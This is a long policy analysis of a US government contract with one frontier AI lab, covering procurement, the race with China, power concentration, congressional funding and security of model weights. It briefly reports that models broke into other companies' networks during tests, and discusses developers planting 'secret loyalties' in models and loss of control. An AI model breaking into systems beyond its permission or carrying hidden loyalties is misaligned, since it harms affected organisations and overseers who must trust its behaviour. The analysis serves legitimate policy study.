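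The Pentagon has already shown some interest in buying this sort of expertise. According to the 2025 contract papers quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, frontier labs could help the department understand and reduce the risks of next-generation models. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, called the claim dubious. She pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests, and doubted that labs with this record should help build the guardrails.

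Her objection also applies to scoring. Officials who rely on labs to explain the risks would also need the labs' help to write the tests, and each lab would recommend tests that it passes. *The Business of Military AI*, from the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a similar problem in defense technology, where industry leaders are gaining influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees products they have a financial stake in. An agency could reduce the problem by hiring testers who work for none of the bidders. It would have to hire them before asking for bids, though, and the hurry that makes a single contractor attractive would also make it tempting to skip this step.

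The outcome depends mostly on who writes the requirements. A civilian agency worried about losing control of a powerful system might set a high minimum safety standard and enforce it. An office that recently asked a supplier for a model that rarely refuses would be more likely to count long testing against a bid. Procurement law would let either agency choose the lab it wanted, as long as it announced its criteria in advance and followed them.

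## Would backing one lab slow the race or concentrate power?

A contract with one lab binds only that lab and the agency that signs it. The other frontier labs would still have their chips, staff and customers, and they would go on training models unless the government took some further step to stop them. The contract alone would therefore neither end the race between American companies nor create a monopoly. Supporters of a national AI project who predict the first result, and critics who predict the second, often leave out that further step.

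### What happens to the other labs?

If the rivals carry on, the contract could speed them up or slow them down. A lab that lost the award might work faster, to show officials that they chose badly and to win the next one. Or its investors might decide that the contractor would win the race, and put their money elsewhere. Nobody has evidence on which effect would be stronger.

The government would have to go beyond the contract to remove the chosen lab's rivals. Congress could require a license for frontier training and grant only one. The government could arrange a merger if it found a way around antitrust law. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) mentions Title I of the Defense Production Act as a possible way to bring other American labs into a national project. The legal doubts about using the Act to impose new terms on a lab would apply here too.

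The government could also hold rival labs back without closing them. If a priority order made chipmakers supply the contractor first, the other labs would have to train with the remaining chips. They would still compete, but from further behind, and officials would never have to announce that they were ending competition.

### One project or several

The research group Forethought published the most careful analysis of a world where one lab has no American rivals left, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought calls it a rough research note. Its argument is based on incentives, and it includes no data.

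With only one project, American labs would no longer race each other. Forethought thinks this benefit may be modest, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow several labs down without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because labs look for faults in one another's models, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

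The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has less need to hurry, so pooling all American computing power could let the United States go slower later. But China might pool its own computing power in response, perhaps more efficiently. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Forethought also doubts that Washington would use a longer lead to pause. If officials had justified the project by the need to beat China, stopping it near the end would be politically difficult.

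On information security, a single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defenses, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought could not tell which effect would be larger.

Forethought is more confident that centralizing would concentrate power. A lone project would have no competitor with the skill to expose its misconduct, and no commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because the president would have one project to attend to instead of several. A charter could require the project to sell access or accept outside oversight, but later officials could drop those requirements, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralizing is very unclear, but its best guess is that it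 would probably be bad because of the concentration of power.

This is a weaker objection to a single-contractor project than it seems, because Forethought lists defense contracting as one way for the government to be heavily involved without centralizing development. A contract that left rival labs free to compete would avoid most of the concentration of power. It would also give up most of the benefits in the analysis, because the labs would keep racing and would not pool their chips.

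### More labs, more chances to fail

Even *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate projects may find it harder to agree on safety standards. The best objection from readers who commented on Forethought's analysis is that each attempt to build AGI carries some chance of disaster, so having more projects raises the overall risk.

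Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With four projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The chances would not be independent, though, because labs that use similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together, and this lowers the 19% toward 5%.

A defender of having several projects did a different calculation. If two out of five labs know how to build the system safely, letting all five try guarantees at least one success, while picking one at random gives only a 40% chance. Both calculations are correct. Which one matters depends on whether a safe system can protect people from an unsafe one built by someone else. If it can't, as might be true when the unsafe system helps design a pandemic, fewer projects are better. Either way, a contract with one lab doesn't reduce the number of projects if its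 rivals are free to continue.

Another objection is that Forethought's conclusion depends heavily on its estimate that the risk from misaligned AI is below 10%. If people lose control of an AI system, it doesn't matter which people were supposed to hold power over it. Someone who put that risk at 50% could accept the rest of the analysis and still prefer one project.

Other readers doubted that the government could secure several labs as well as one, since a thief could target the least secure. One feared that the president would put someone in charge who took none of the dangers seriously. Another expected centralization to slow progress enormously, citing nuclear fusion, where progress nearly stopped as one favored design replaced many competing efforts. Someone else replied that fusion had probably centralized because it was hard. The fusion example is inconclusive, but if the comparison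 holds, a single project might be slower than both its supporters and its critics expect.

### Would China speed up, or strike?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that an American bid for an AI monopoly would invite sabotage. They imagine a Manhattan Project in which the government uses the Defense Production Act to send chips to a desert compound, where top researchers try to build superintelligence. China could see the compound by satellite. They think it would act before the project succeeded, because an American superintelligence would threaten China's survival whether or not the Americans kept control of it.

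China could start with espionage, then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and later escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centers or wider hostilities. Burying the data center would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long as usual, the project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already exists.

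The evidence on whether a country would attack a rival to stop its AI development comes mostly from nuclear history, and it is mixed. The examples include Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program, and Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Only the Stuxnet attack took place, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over seemingly harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. They add that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to attack to prevent it. This could change if one side saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself, but until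 then theft and quiet sabotage are much more likely than missile strikes.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, China has a strong reason to stop an American project. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace and the United States gains little. If it can't, it may attack. In a war game the paper cites, the countries that were behind regularly ended up using military force, though a game is weak evidence about what real governments would do.

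They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like both to hold back, but would rather race than be the only one that doesn't. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if:

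10p > p + 1, or p > 1/9

So a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. This threshold depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone is worth 8, the threshold rises to one third. If it is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the other side does, which turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

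In effect, people who want to race put the value above 10 because they expect the winner to be safe afterward. Katzke and Futerman put it low because they expect the winner to face a risk of war, a system it may not be able to control, and the possible end of its own democracy. The disagreement over racing is therefore mostly about what happens to the winner, which the mathematics can't determine.

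### Can one lab spend a national lead?

Supporters of a national project reasonably reply that a long lead leaves time for caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted a government project, argued that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do extra safety work at the most dangerous stage.

A single contractor can use its lead over China to make its model safer without shrinking the American lead only if the other American labs pause too. Suppose the contractor is nine months ahead of China but only three months ahead of the next American lab, and it pauses for six months to work on safety. It is then still three months ahead of China, but the other American lab has caught up halfway through the pause and is now three months ahead of the contractor. The American lead over China has shrunk from nine months to six, and the lab now in front may have done none of the extra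 safety work. To avoid this, officials would have to absorb the rival labs or impose the same pause on all of them by regulation.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan because it assumes either that China would not attack first and would then accept American terms, or that the United States could overthrow China's government without intolerable losses. The plan also needs a president who wants to use the lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The labs' pauses in 2026 at least show that some companies will give up weeks of progress, but no government has yet done so on a project of its own.

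Another reply is that a contract would change little because foreign rivals are already racing against private American labs. Hendrycks and colleagues support this reply by writing that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. If China fears those projects, it already has reason to sabotage them, even without a government contract.

But it is far from clear that China is racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and behavior don't obviously suggest it is trying to get there first. The US government hasn't consistently behaved that way either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips. China could still have a secret program, because this evidence covers only public behavior. But if China isn't racing,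 a formal American project could give Beijing the proof it now lacks that the US intends to get there first. The contract would do more damage in this way if the president announced it as a new Manhattan Project than if it looked like another defense purchase.

### How MIRI rates a national project

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to lead to disaster by default if it is built soon. They compare a US National Project with three alternatives. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies lead and the government intervenes little. In Threat of Sabotage, countries keep each other's AI projects slow by threatening to disrupt them. Off Switch and Halt, which they prefer, involves building the capacity to stop dangerous AI work worldwide and eventually using it.

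| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

Compared with Light-Touch, the National Project is rated better on misuse, because fewer people can get hold of dangerous models, and worse on war and lock-in. "Lock-in" here means a bad state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship. The ratings are the judgments of two people with a strong view about the danger, not results from a model or survey.

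Barnett and Scher include "championing a particular developer" among the forms that a National Project could take, but they also expect the government to sign contracts with AI companies under Light-Touch. The two scenarios differ in whether officials or company boards are in charge. A single-contractor project gives officials the authority to start or stop development, so it belongs with the National Project even if rival labs carry on. It would therefore alarm China much as a National Project would, while the other labs went on releasing capable models that criminals and terrorists might use. On these ratings, championing one lab and leaving the rest alone could combine the high war risk of a National Project with the high misuse risk of Light-Touch.

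MIRI's researchers see some advantages in centralizing. Bringing the other labs in could lengthen the American lead and reduce the pressure to rush. It would also make a later halt simpler, because officials would have fewer developers to stop, and the project could assign its staff to design the technology to enforce the halt. These advantages too depend on absorbing or stopping the rival labs.

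### What the president and the company would each gain

If few others had anything comparable to the finished model, the government's copy could expand what a president can do at home. A president who wants to do something illegal needs many people to help, and some will refuse, delay or tell a reporter. A model that could do the work of thousands of analysts, hackers and administrators would remove much of that resistance, unless its developers had trained it to refuse too. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people controlling a superintelligence, whether in one company or in the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a coup far more likely.

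The company's power would come from being hard to replace and hard to inspect. Forethought warns that developers could give a model "secret loyalties", hidden biases toward their own interests or those of a small group. Such biases would be easier to hide if no other lab had the skill and the motive to look for them.

One advantage of a contract over a government lab is that it keeps the authority and most of the expertise in separate institutions. The company can sue or refuse to continue, and the agency can inspect the company's work or end the contract. But they would check each other only where their interests differ, and both might prefer that Congress not hear about a test that went badly.

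These claims are untested because nobody has yet owned such a system. Some evidence supports the milder claim that an administration will use its buying power against a company that resists it. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic, and a federal court found that part of the campaign was unlawful retaliation.

If rival labs kept developing frontier AI, both the president and the contractor would be less powerful. The company with the most capable model has changed about once every three months since early 2024, so other labs would probably have a similar model before long. This is reassuring if AI keeps improving at roughly its present rate, but much less so if the contractor's model can speed up the contractor's own research, because a lead of a few months could then become very large.

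### What secrecy does to the checks

Congress can normally call officials and executives to testify and ask auditors to examine a program. But for the most secret defense programs, the law lets the defense secretary limit reports to the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee investigating waste in war spending, began asking about the plutonium plant at Hanford. Secretary of War Stimson asked him to stop, and he agreed. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945. House leaders got their first briefing in February 1944, after the Army had run the project for well over a year.

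Secrecy would also weaken the courts. The government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security, and this can end a case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors said they had failed to build a stealth aircraft because the government withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The Supreme Court held that judges could not decide the claim without exposing secrets, and it granted neither side relief. The same could happen to an AI contractor in a dispute over a secret safety test. Outsiders would do even worse, because they would usually have to show that the model had harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who could not prove that the government was listening to them. Anthropic won in California partly because the Pentagon's memo was thin and the judge could discuss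 it openly.

The contractor's staff would know the most, but the government could prosecute them for telling the press. They could lawfully take a concern to an inspector general or to a cleared congressional committee. However, an inspector general's independence depends on the president, and in January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Secret projects also divide the work so that each person sees only part of it, and an engineer who finds a strange bias in a model might never learn what officials were using the model for.

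Of the four checks, rival labs are the one that a secret contract would weaken least. They couldn't test a classified model or publish its faults, but secrecy wouldn't stop them from building a comparable model and selling it to everyone else. They could also give Congress expert advice that doesn't come from the contractor. However, they are the one check that would disappear completely if the government absorbed or closed them.

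A project of this size would be hard to hide from China, and Chinese intelligence officers could end up knowing more about it than most members of Congress do. Katzke and Futerman think its energy use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers would reveal it.

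## Could Congress fund the contract in time?

A contract that leaves the other labs alone would not require a law to close or merge companies, but it would require money that only Congress can provide. How long Congress takes would depend partly on how much the agency requests, and reasonable estimates of that amount differ by more than a factor of ten.

### What the project might cost

Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) scales spending on two earlier national projects to today's economy. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, which would now be about $122 billion a year. NASA spent about 0.8% of GDP at the peak of the Apollo program, which would now be about $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho estimate that by the end of 2027, a project on that scale could complete a training run about 500 times larger than any before July 2025.

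Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned more than $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, about six times a Manhattan-scale year. Much of this pays for data centers that serve customers, so the total overstates what one model would cost. OpenAI's plans are a closer comparison. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, or about $120 billion a year over five years. If OpenAI can raise the money, it will be spending at about the rate of a Manhattan-scale program without a government contract.

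Berg and Ho also assume that the government would pool the whole industry's chips. They think this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and advance progress by about a year. A single contractor whose rivals kept their chips would get neither benefit.

But the government might not have to pay anything like $122 billion, because the lab would keep its customers and investors and go on paying for most of its own computing. The agency would pay for what the contract added. Suppose that extra security and testing cost $3 billion a year, and running the government's copy of the model costs $4 billion. The lab would also want compensation for the risk that officials stop a training run. If the run uses $30 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over four years, a three-month stop wastes about $1.9 billion, though the lab could reduce this by using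 the chips for customers in the meantime. The total is about $9 billion a year. (The amounts are invented, but the four-year lifetime is the one Berg and Ho use.)

That would be a large defense program but not an extraordinary one. The draft defense spending bill for fiscal 2027 includes about $14 billion for the Joint Strike Fighter, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. A year of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would take 11% of the entire bill.

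The cheaper contract would make it harder for an agency to use its start/stop authority. The lab would still depend on sales and couldn't afford a long stop, so its executives and shareholders would press officials to let the run continue.

### How money reaches a new program

Federal money normally goes through three stages before a contractor can rely on it. The first is authorization, in which Congress passes a law that sets up a program or lets an agency run it, often with a limit on spending. For the military, this usually happens in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. An authorization provides no money, so a lab could not bill the government for a $9 billion AI project that Congress had only authorized.

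The money comes from an appropriation, a second law that lets the agency commit a certain amount for a certain purpose and period. Congress is supposed to pass 12 appropriations bills before each fiscal year begins on October 1. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which manages spending for the president, then releases the money to agencies in portions.

An obligation arises when the government becomes legally bound to pay, usually when an official signs the contract. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to sign for more money than Congress has provided, or before Congress has provided any. An official who knowingly breaks this law can go to prison for up to two years. An agency can choose a lab in advance and make the contract conditional on funding, but the lab works at its own risk until the money comes.

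When Congress misses its October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's levels. These stopgaps generally block new programs unless Congress writes in an exception, called an anomaly, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026) explains. An agency might be able to fund a small AI contract by treating it as part of an existing program. It would have trouble doing that with a $9 billion contract, because the Pentagon's four AI awards in 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million.

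Congress last passed all its spending bills on time for fiscal 1997. In fiscal 2025 the military spent a full year under a stopgap continuing resolution for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

If Congress failed to pass a stopgap funding bill and the government shut down, even a funded project could be delayed. According to Mondaq, contractors with money already available may continue working, but approvals and contract changes could stall. If officials had to decide whether training may continue, the lab could have the money for the next stage but have to wait for them to return to work and approve it.

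### Where Congress stands in December 2026

The current stopgap expires on December 11. At the end of November, the House had passed three of the 12 spending bills for fiscal 2027 and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, has published drafts of all 12, but the law firm Akin expects them to be used in negotiations rather than reach the Senate floor (*The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026).

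Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats are hundreds of billions of dollars apart on total spending. Some Democrats also want any new stopgap funding bill to forbid further spending on the war with Iran. OMB has sent Congress a list of exceptions for a stopgap that would last until March 31, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

Some of the requests on the list are very large, including more than $20 billion for submarines and $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system. Akin mentions no request for a frontier AI project. Congress has supported the submarine program for years, while Golden Dome has met some resistance even though it is one of the president's priorities. An AI contract that Congress had never debated would probably be harder to fund than either.

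The defense authorization bill is unfinished too. The House passed its version 216 to 212, and that version would renew the Defense Production Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, but the two chambers still have to agree on a final text. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reported that the September stopgap extended expiring defense production powers. The government may therefore keep its power to compel a lab while it still lacks the money to hire one.

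In January, Democrats will take control of both chambers. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro are expected to lead the committees that write the spending bills. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republican votes. A bill will normally also need Trump's signature.

Akin expects both women to insist on limits to "pocket rescissions", in which the White House asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress acts. A lab should welcome such limits, because without them a president who changed his mind could withhold the contract's funding until it expired, even after Congress had appropriated it.

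The new majority may be less welcoming to the project itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Several billion dollars for one lab chosen by Trump's officials would be an obvious target. Democrats might still like more public control over AI. Lau and colleagues also describe a new bipartisan House caucus that wants to curb the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership. Its members could support a contract with strict safety conditions. Although the election makes unconditional funding less likely, conditional funding remains uncertain, and nobody has yet asked the new Congress to vote on such a contract.

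### How far the labs would move in the meantime

A president who wanted the contract could request funding for it in the fiscal 2028 budget, which is due in early February 2027. If Congress passed the spending bill on time, the money would be available on October 1, 2027. If the bill was six months late, as the fiscal 2027 bill may be, the money would come around April 2028. A full-year continuing resolution without an exception for the contract would delay the money until October 2028.

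Each delay in the table starts in December 2026. The figures assume that Congress agrees to the request, the agency chooses a lab while it waits, and no losing bidder gets the work stopped. They also assume that the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index keeps rising by 14 points a year, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a rate Epoch AI examined in earlier work.

| When the money comes | Wait | Rise in the top score | Growth of the largest training run |
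|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027, through a special exception | 4 months | 5 points | 1.6 times |
| October 2027, if fiscal 2028 is on time | 10 months | 12 points | 3.2 times |
| April 2028, if it is six months late | 16 months | 19 points | 6.3 times |
| October 2028, after a full-year stopgap | 22 months | 26 points | 12.7 times |

The third row seems the most realistic. Its 19-point rise is much larger than the 11-point gap that left Meta badly behind in April 2025. At the recent rate, the leading lab would also change about five times during the wait, so if the agency had already chosen a lab, that lab might no longer be in the lead.

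The price would rise as well. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. If training runs use four times as much computing each year, their price would therefore roughly triple annually and reach about 4.5 times its starting level after 16 months. If an agency asked in December 2026 for the current price of a frontier run, that amount would cover less than a quarter of the price by April 2028. The agency could ask for 4.5 times the current price, but it would then have to persuade Congress to fund a price increase that had not happened yet.

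If the lab needed a year after signing to train and refine the model, it would finish around April 2029. The funding would be too late if another lab reached AIR-10 before then, but early enough if AIR-10 was five or ten years away. Four participants in the IAPS workshop worried that it would be too late, but nobody knows which case is more likely.

Congress can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 it passed about $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency. A frightening AI incident, or convincing evidence that China was ahead, might lead Congress to fund the contract as quickly. But officials who waited for such an event would be starting the project when they already needed its results.

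### Ways around the wait

The Pentagon could start with money it already has. Officials can move funds within an account, and Congress lets them transfer a limited amount between accounts, about $6 billion in fiscal 2024. Transfers must serve unforeseen military needs of higher priority and can't pay for anything Congress has refused to fund. By custom, officials get the defense committees' approval before making large changes or starting new programs.

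A determined administration might ignore the custom, as the Pentagon did in 2019 when it moved $2.5 billion toward Trump's border wall without the committees' approval. An appeals court later found the transfers unlawful, but the Supreme Court had already let the spending continue during the lawsuit. A few billion dollars could pay for the first year of a modest contract, though not one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A lab relying on the money would also have to worry about the courts and an angry Congress.

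Until January 3, Republicans could also fund the contract through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws with a simple majority. The stopgap's limits would not apply to that money. The House has passed a blueprint for a reconciliation bill with another $60 billion for defense, and Defense Secretary Hegseth wants at least $350 billion by this route whatever the election result, according to Defense Daily. After January 3, any such bill would need Democratic votes in both chambers, so Republicans have little time left to fund a contract over Democratic objections.

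The US-China commission made a more ambitious proposal in 2024, recommending that Congress give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. This would let an agency commit to several years of work in one contract and promise the company a fee if the government canceled early. A lab could then buy chips and hire staff with less fear of losing the work.

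Even with multiyear authority, Congress would still have to fund the contract each year. The Senate's draft defense bill includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts for nine kinds of munitions, and the committee's Republicans say that Congress should fund such contracts every year. The commission asked for funding along with the authority. Ordinary multiyear rules are meant for products with a stable design and little technical risk, such as missiles already in production. An experimental AI system meets neither condition, so Congress would have to write a special rule.

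The government could also pay only on delivery. The lab would finance the training, and the government would pay if the finished model passed agreed tests. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorized the vaccine and the company delivered it. Pfizer used its own money for development.

This protects taxpayers from paying for a failure, but it helps less with the timing problem than it seems to. If the contract binds the government to pay on delivery, the agency needs the appropriation when it signs. If payment depends on a future vote, the lab risks spending its money and then having Congress refuse to pay. VaxGen, a small drug company, took a related risk with the $877 million contract it won in 2004 for an anthrax vaccine. The government canceled the contract two years later, after VaxGen had missed a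 deadline and before it had delivered any vaccine.

Investors would charge for that risk. If the lab spends $10 billion and its investors want a 15% annual return, the government would have to pay at least about $13.2 billion two years later to cover the spending and the return. The government would also have less influence during training, because it couldn't threaten to withhold payments it wasn't yet making. A safety-focused lab might see that as an advantage.

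The government could also offer land, electricity or data instead of cash. Electricity is a small part of the cost but can take a long time to get. Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts for the largest training run they consider, more than New York City uses on average. They put the price of the power plants at around $8 billion, which is about 1% of three years of spending at Apollo scale. But plants of more than 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho think the government could get the power much sooner by using the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, or by taking over power from nearby plants.

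Federal sites and priority orders could therefore help a lab far more by saving time than by saving money. They wouldn't supply its chips or pay its researchers. Residents who already blame data centers for higher electricity bills would probably object. Federal data might be useful for training a scientific or military model, but a general frontier model needs much more than that.

### What companies give for free

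Companies could also cover some of the cost, as they have for the Genesis Mission. Eleven companies pledged a combined $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing at a summit on October 8, 2026, which was accompanied by the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

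The pledges are credits and tools rather than cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* noted that the White House did not say what period the pledges cover, how agencies would share them or how it calculated their value. Amazon's cloud division is spreading its $50 million of credits over up to three years. If companies valued their credits at list prices, they may be giving up much less than $2.4 billion. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* pointed out that it is also unclear how the companies will set computing aside for scientists while paying customers want it.

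Some of the money may appear in more than one announcement. In July the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from partners. That and the October pledges would total at least $3.2 billion, but FedScoop's later count of all industry pledges was $2.5 billion.

Even at face value, $2.4 billion is 2% of a year of Manhattan-scale spending. It would cover about a quarter of the $9 billion contract in the earlier example if the companies let the government spend it on one lab. They almost certainly wouldn't, because Google has no reason to donate computing to train OpenAI's next model.

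That last problem suggests a possible advantage for a consortium, whose members could pool their own resources. Genesis doesn't support the idea that a consortium could do without public money, though. The $5 billion from federal agencies is over twice what the companies pledged in October. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reports that one federal program offered $293 million to research teams and required the large teams to include a private partner. FedScoop's *Energy adds more AI startups to Genesis Mission Consortium* reported in July that the Energy Department was still asking Congress for more money.

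The Pentagon expects to commit more than $200 million to Genesis in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Congress has not yet passed a spending bill for fiscal 2027, so the consortium may have to wait for the larger amount, just as a single contractor would.

Genesis is a research program, so it doesn't prove that a consortium of frontier labs would need public money to build one model together. The largest technology companies could easily afford to build it themselves. But they would want something in return for diverting chips from their customers and accepting federal control, and the government would still need to pay for inspectors, secure facilities and using its copy of the model. A single lab could also finance its own training, especially after a stock sale like Anthropic's.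 Private money therefore makes either arrangement cheaper for the government, and it gives the consortium an advantage only if its members are more willing than a single lab to work without pay.

Agencies also generally need legal permission to accept gifts, including those from companies, partly because they could otherwise use the gifts to run programs that Congress had declined to fund.

### Is the delay worth having?

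That restriction reflects the best argument for slow funding. If an agency has to request money, Congress can ask what the project is for, who controls the finished model and what would make officials stop it. Congress can also attach conditions, such as independent tests before the next payment, or forbid federal funding for purposes it opposes, as the Democratic senators want to do with the war in Iran.

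Annual funding also gives Congress a regular chance to end the project. In 1993 it canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion. Congress could stop an AI project the same way, without depending on the agency or the lab. This power would be especially valuable if secrecy had weakened the checks provided by the courts, the press and most congressional oversight.

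Several ways of avoiding the delay would also remove some of this control. If a lab trained the model with its own money and expected payment on delivery, it would reach the most dangerous stage before Congress had to vote on the cost. Reprogramming existing funds might involve only a few committee leaders. The Army was able to keep the atomic bomb secret from House leaders for so long partly because it paid for the early work from broad wartime accounts.

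But waiting does not in itself make anyone more careful. A continuing resolution blocks a project however careful it is, and Congress can delay funding for months over an unrelated dispute, such as one about Iran. Other labs would keep training in the meantime, so a 16-month wait for one contract might not slow AI development at all. The wait could even make the project less safe if officials shortened the tests to recover lost time.

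Congress could avoid much of the delay and still have a say by voting on the money before the government needs the contract. In the early 2000s, it set aside about $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a program to buy medicines against biological and other attacks, including many that companies were still developing. Congress could create a similar reserve for AI and specify the safety conditions, the agency in charge and the circumstances in which officials could use the money. The reserve would have to be large enough to cover the rising cost of training, and members of Congress would have to trust a future president with it.

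## Would a private lab protect the project less well than a government one?

Some of the money Congress approves for a contract would have to go toward keeping spies out. One participant in the workshop behind *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* objected that a private contractor would probably have weaker cybersecurity than a government lab. That is plausible given how frontier labs work today, but there is no government frontier lab to compare them with. A fairer test is to compare how well agencies and their contractors have protected other secrets that foreign spies badly wanted.

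### What a spy would want

The most obvious target is the model weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), they are so valuable because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's restrictions. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (pieces of words).

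A lab's research methods may be worth more than its model weights in the long run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, though only if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. Methods are also much harder to protect, because a researcher could reveal an important training technique in one conversation, whereas the weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers.

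The project's plans need protection too. If Chinese intelligence learned that the model had failed a safety test and that training would stop for three months, Beijing would know how long it had to catch up. Officials and congressional staff would know parts of the plan, so it could leak even if the lab's own security were perfect.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five classes, mainly by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A system at SL3, for example, will probably stop attackers in the three weakest classes.

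| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
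| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Disloyal employees have far less money than the gangs in their class, but they start inside the building.

RAND estimated that the most capable states can run more than 100 of the $10 million operations a year, but only a few of the largest. If the US government announced that one AI system would decide its competition with China, that system would surely be a target of one of the largest operations.

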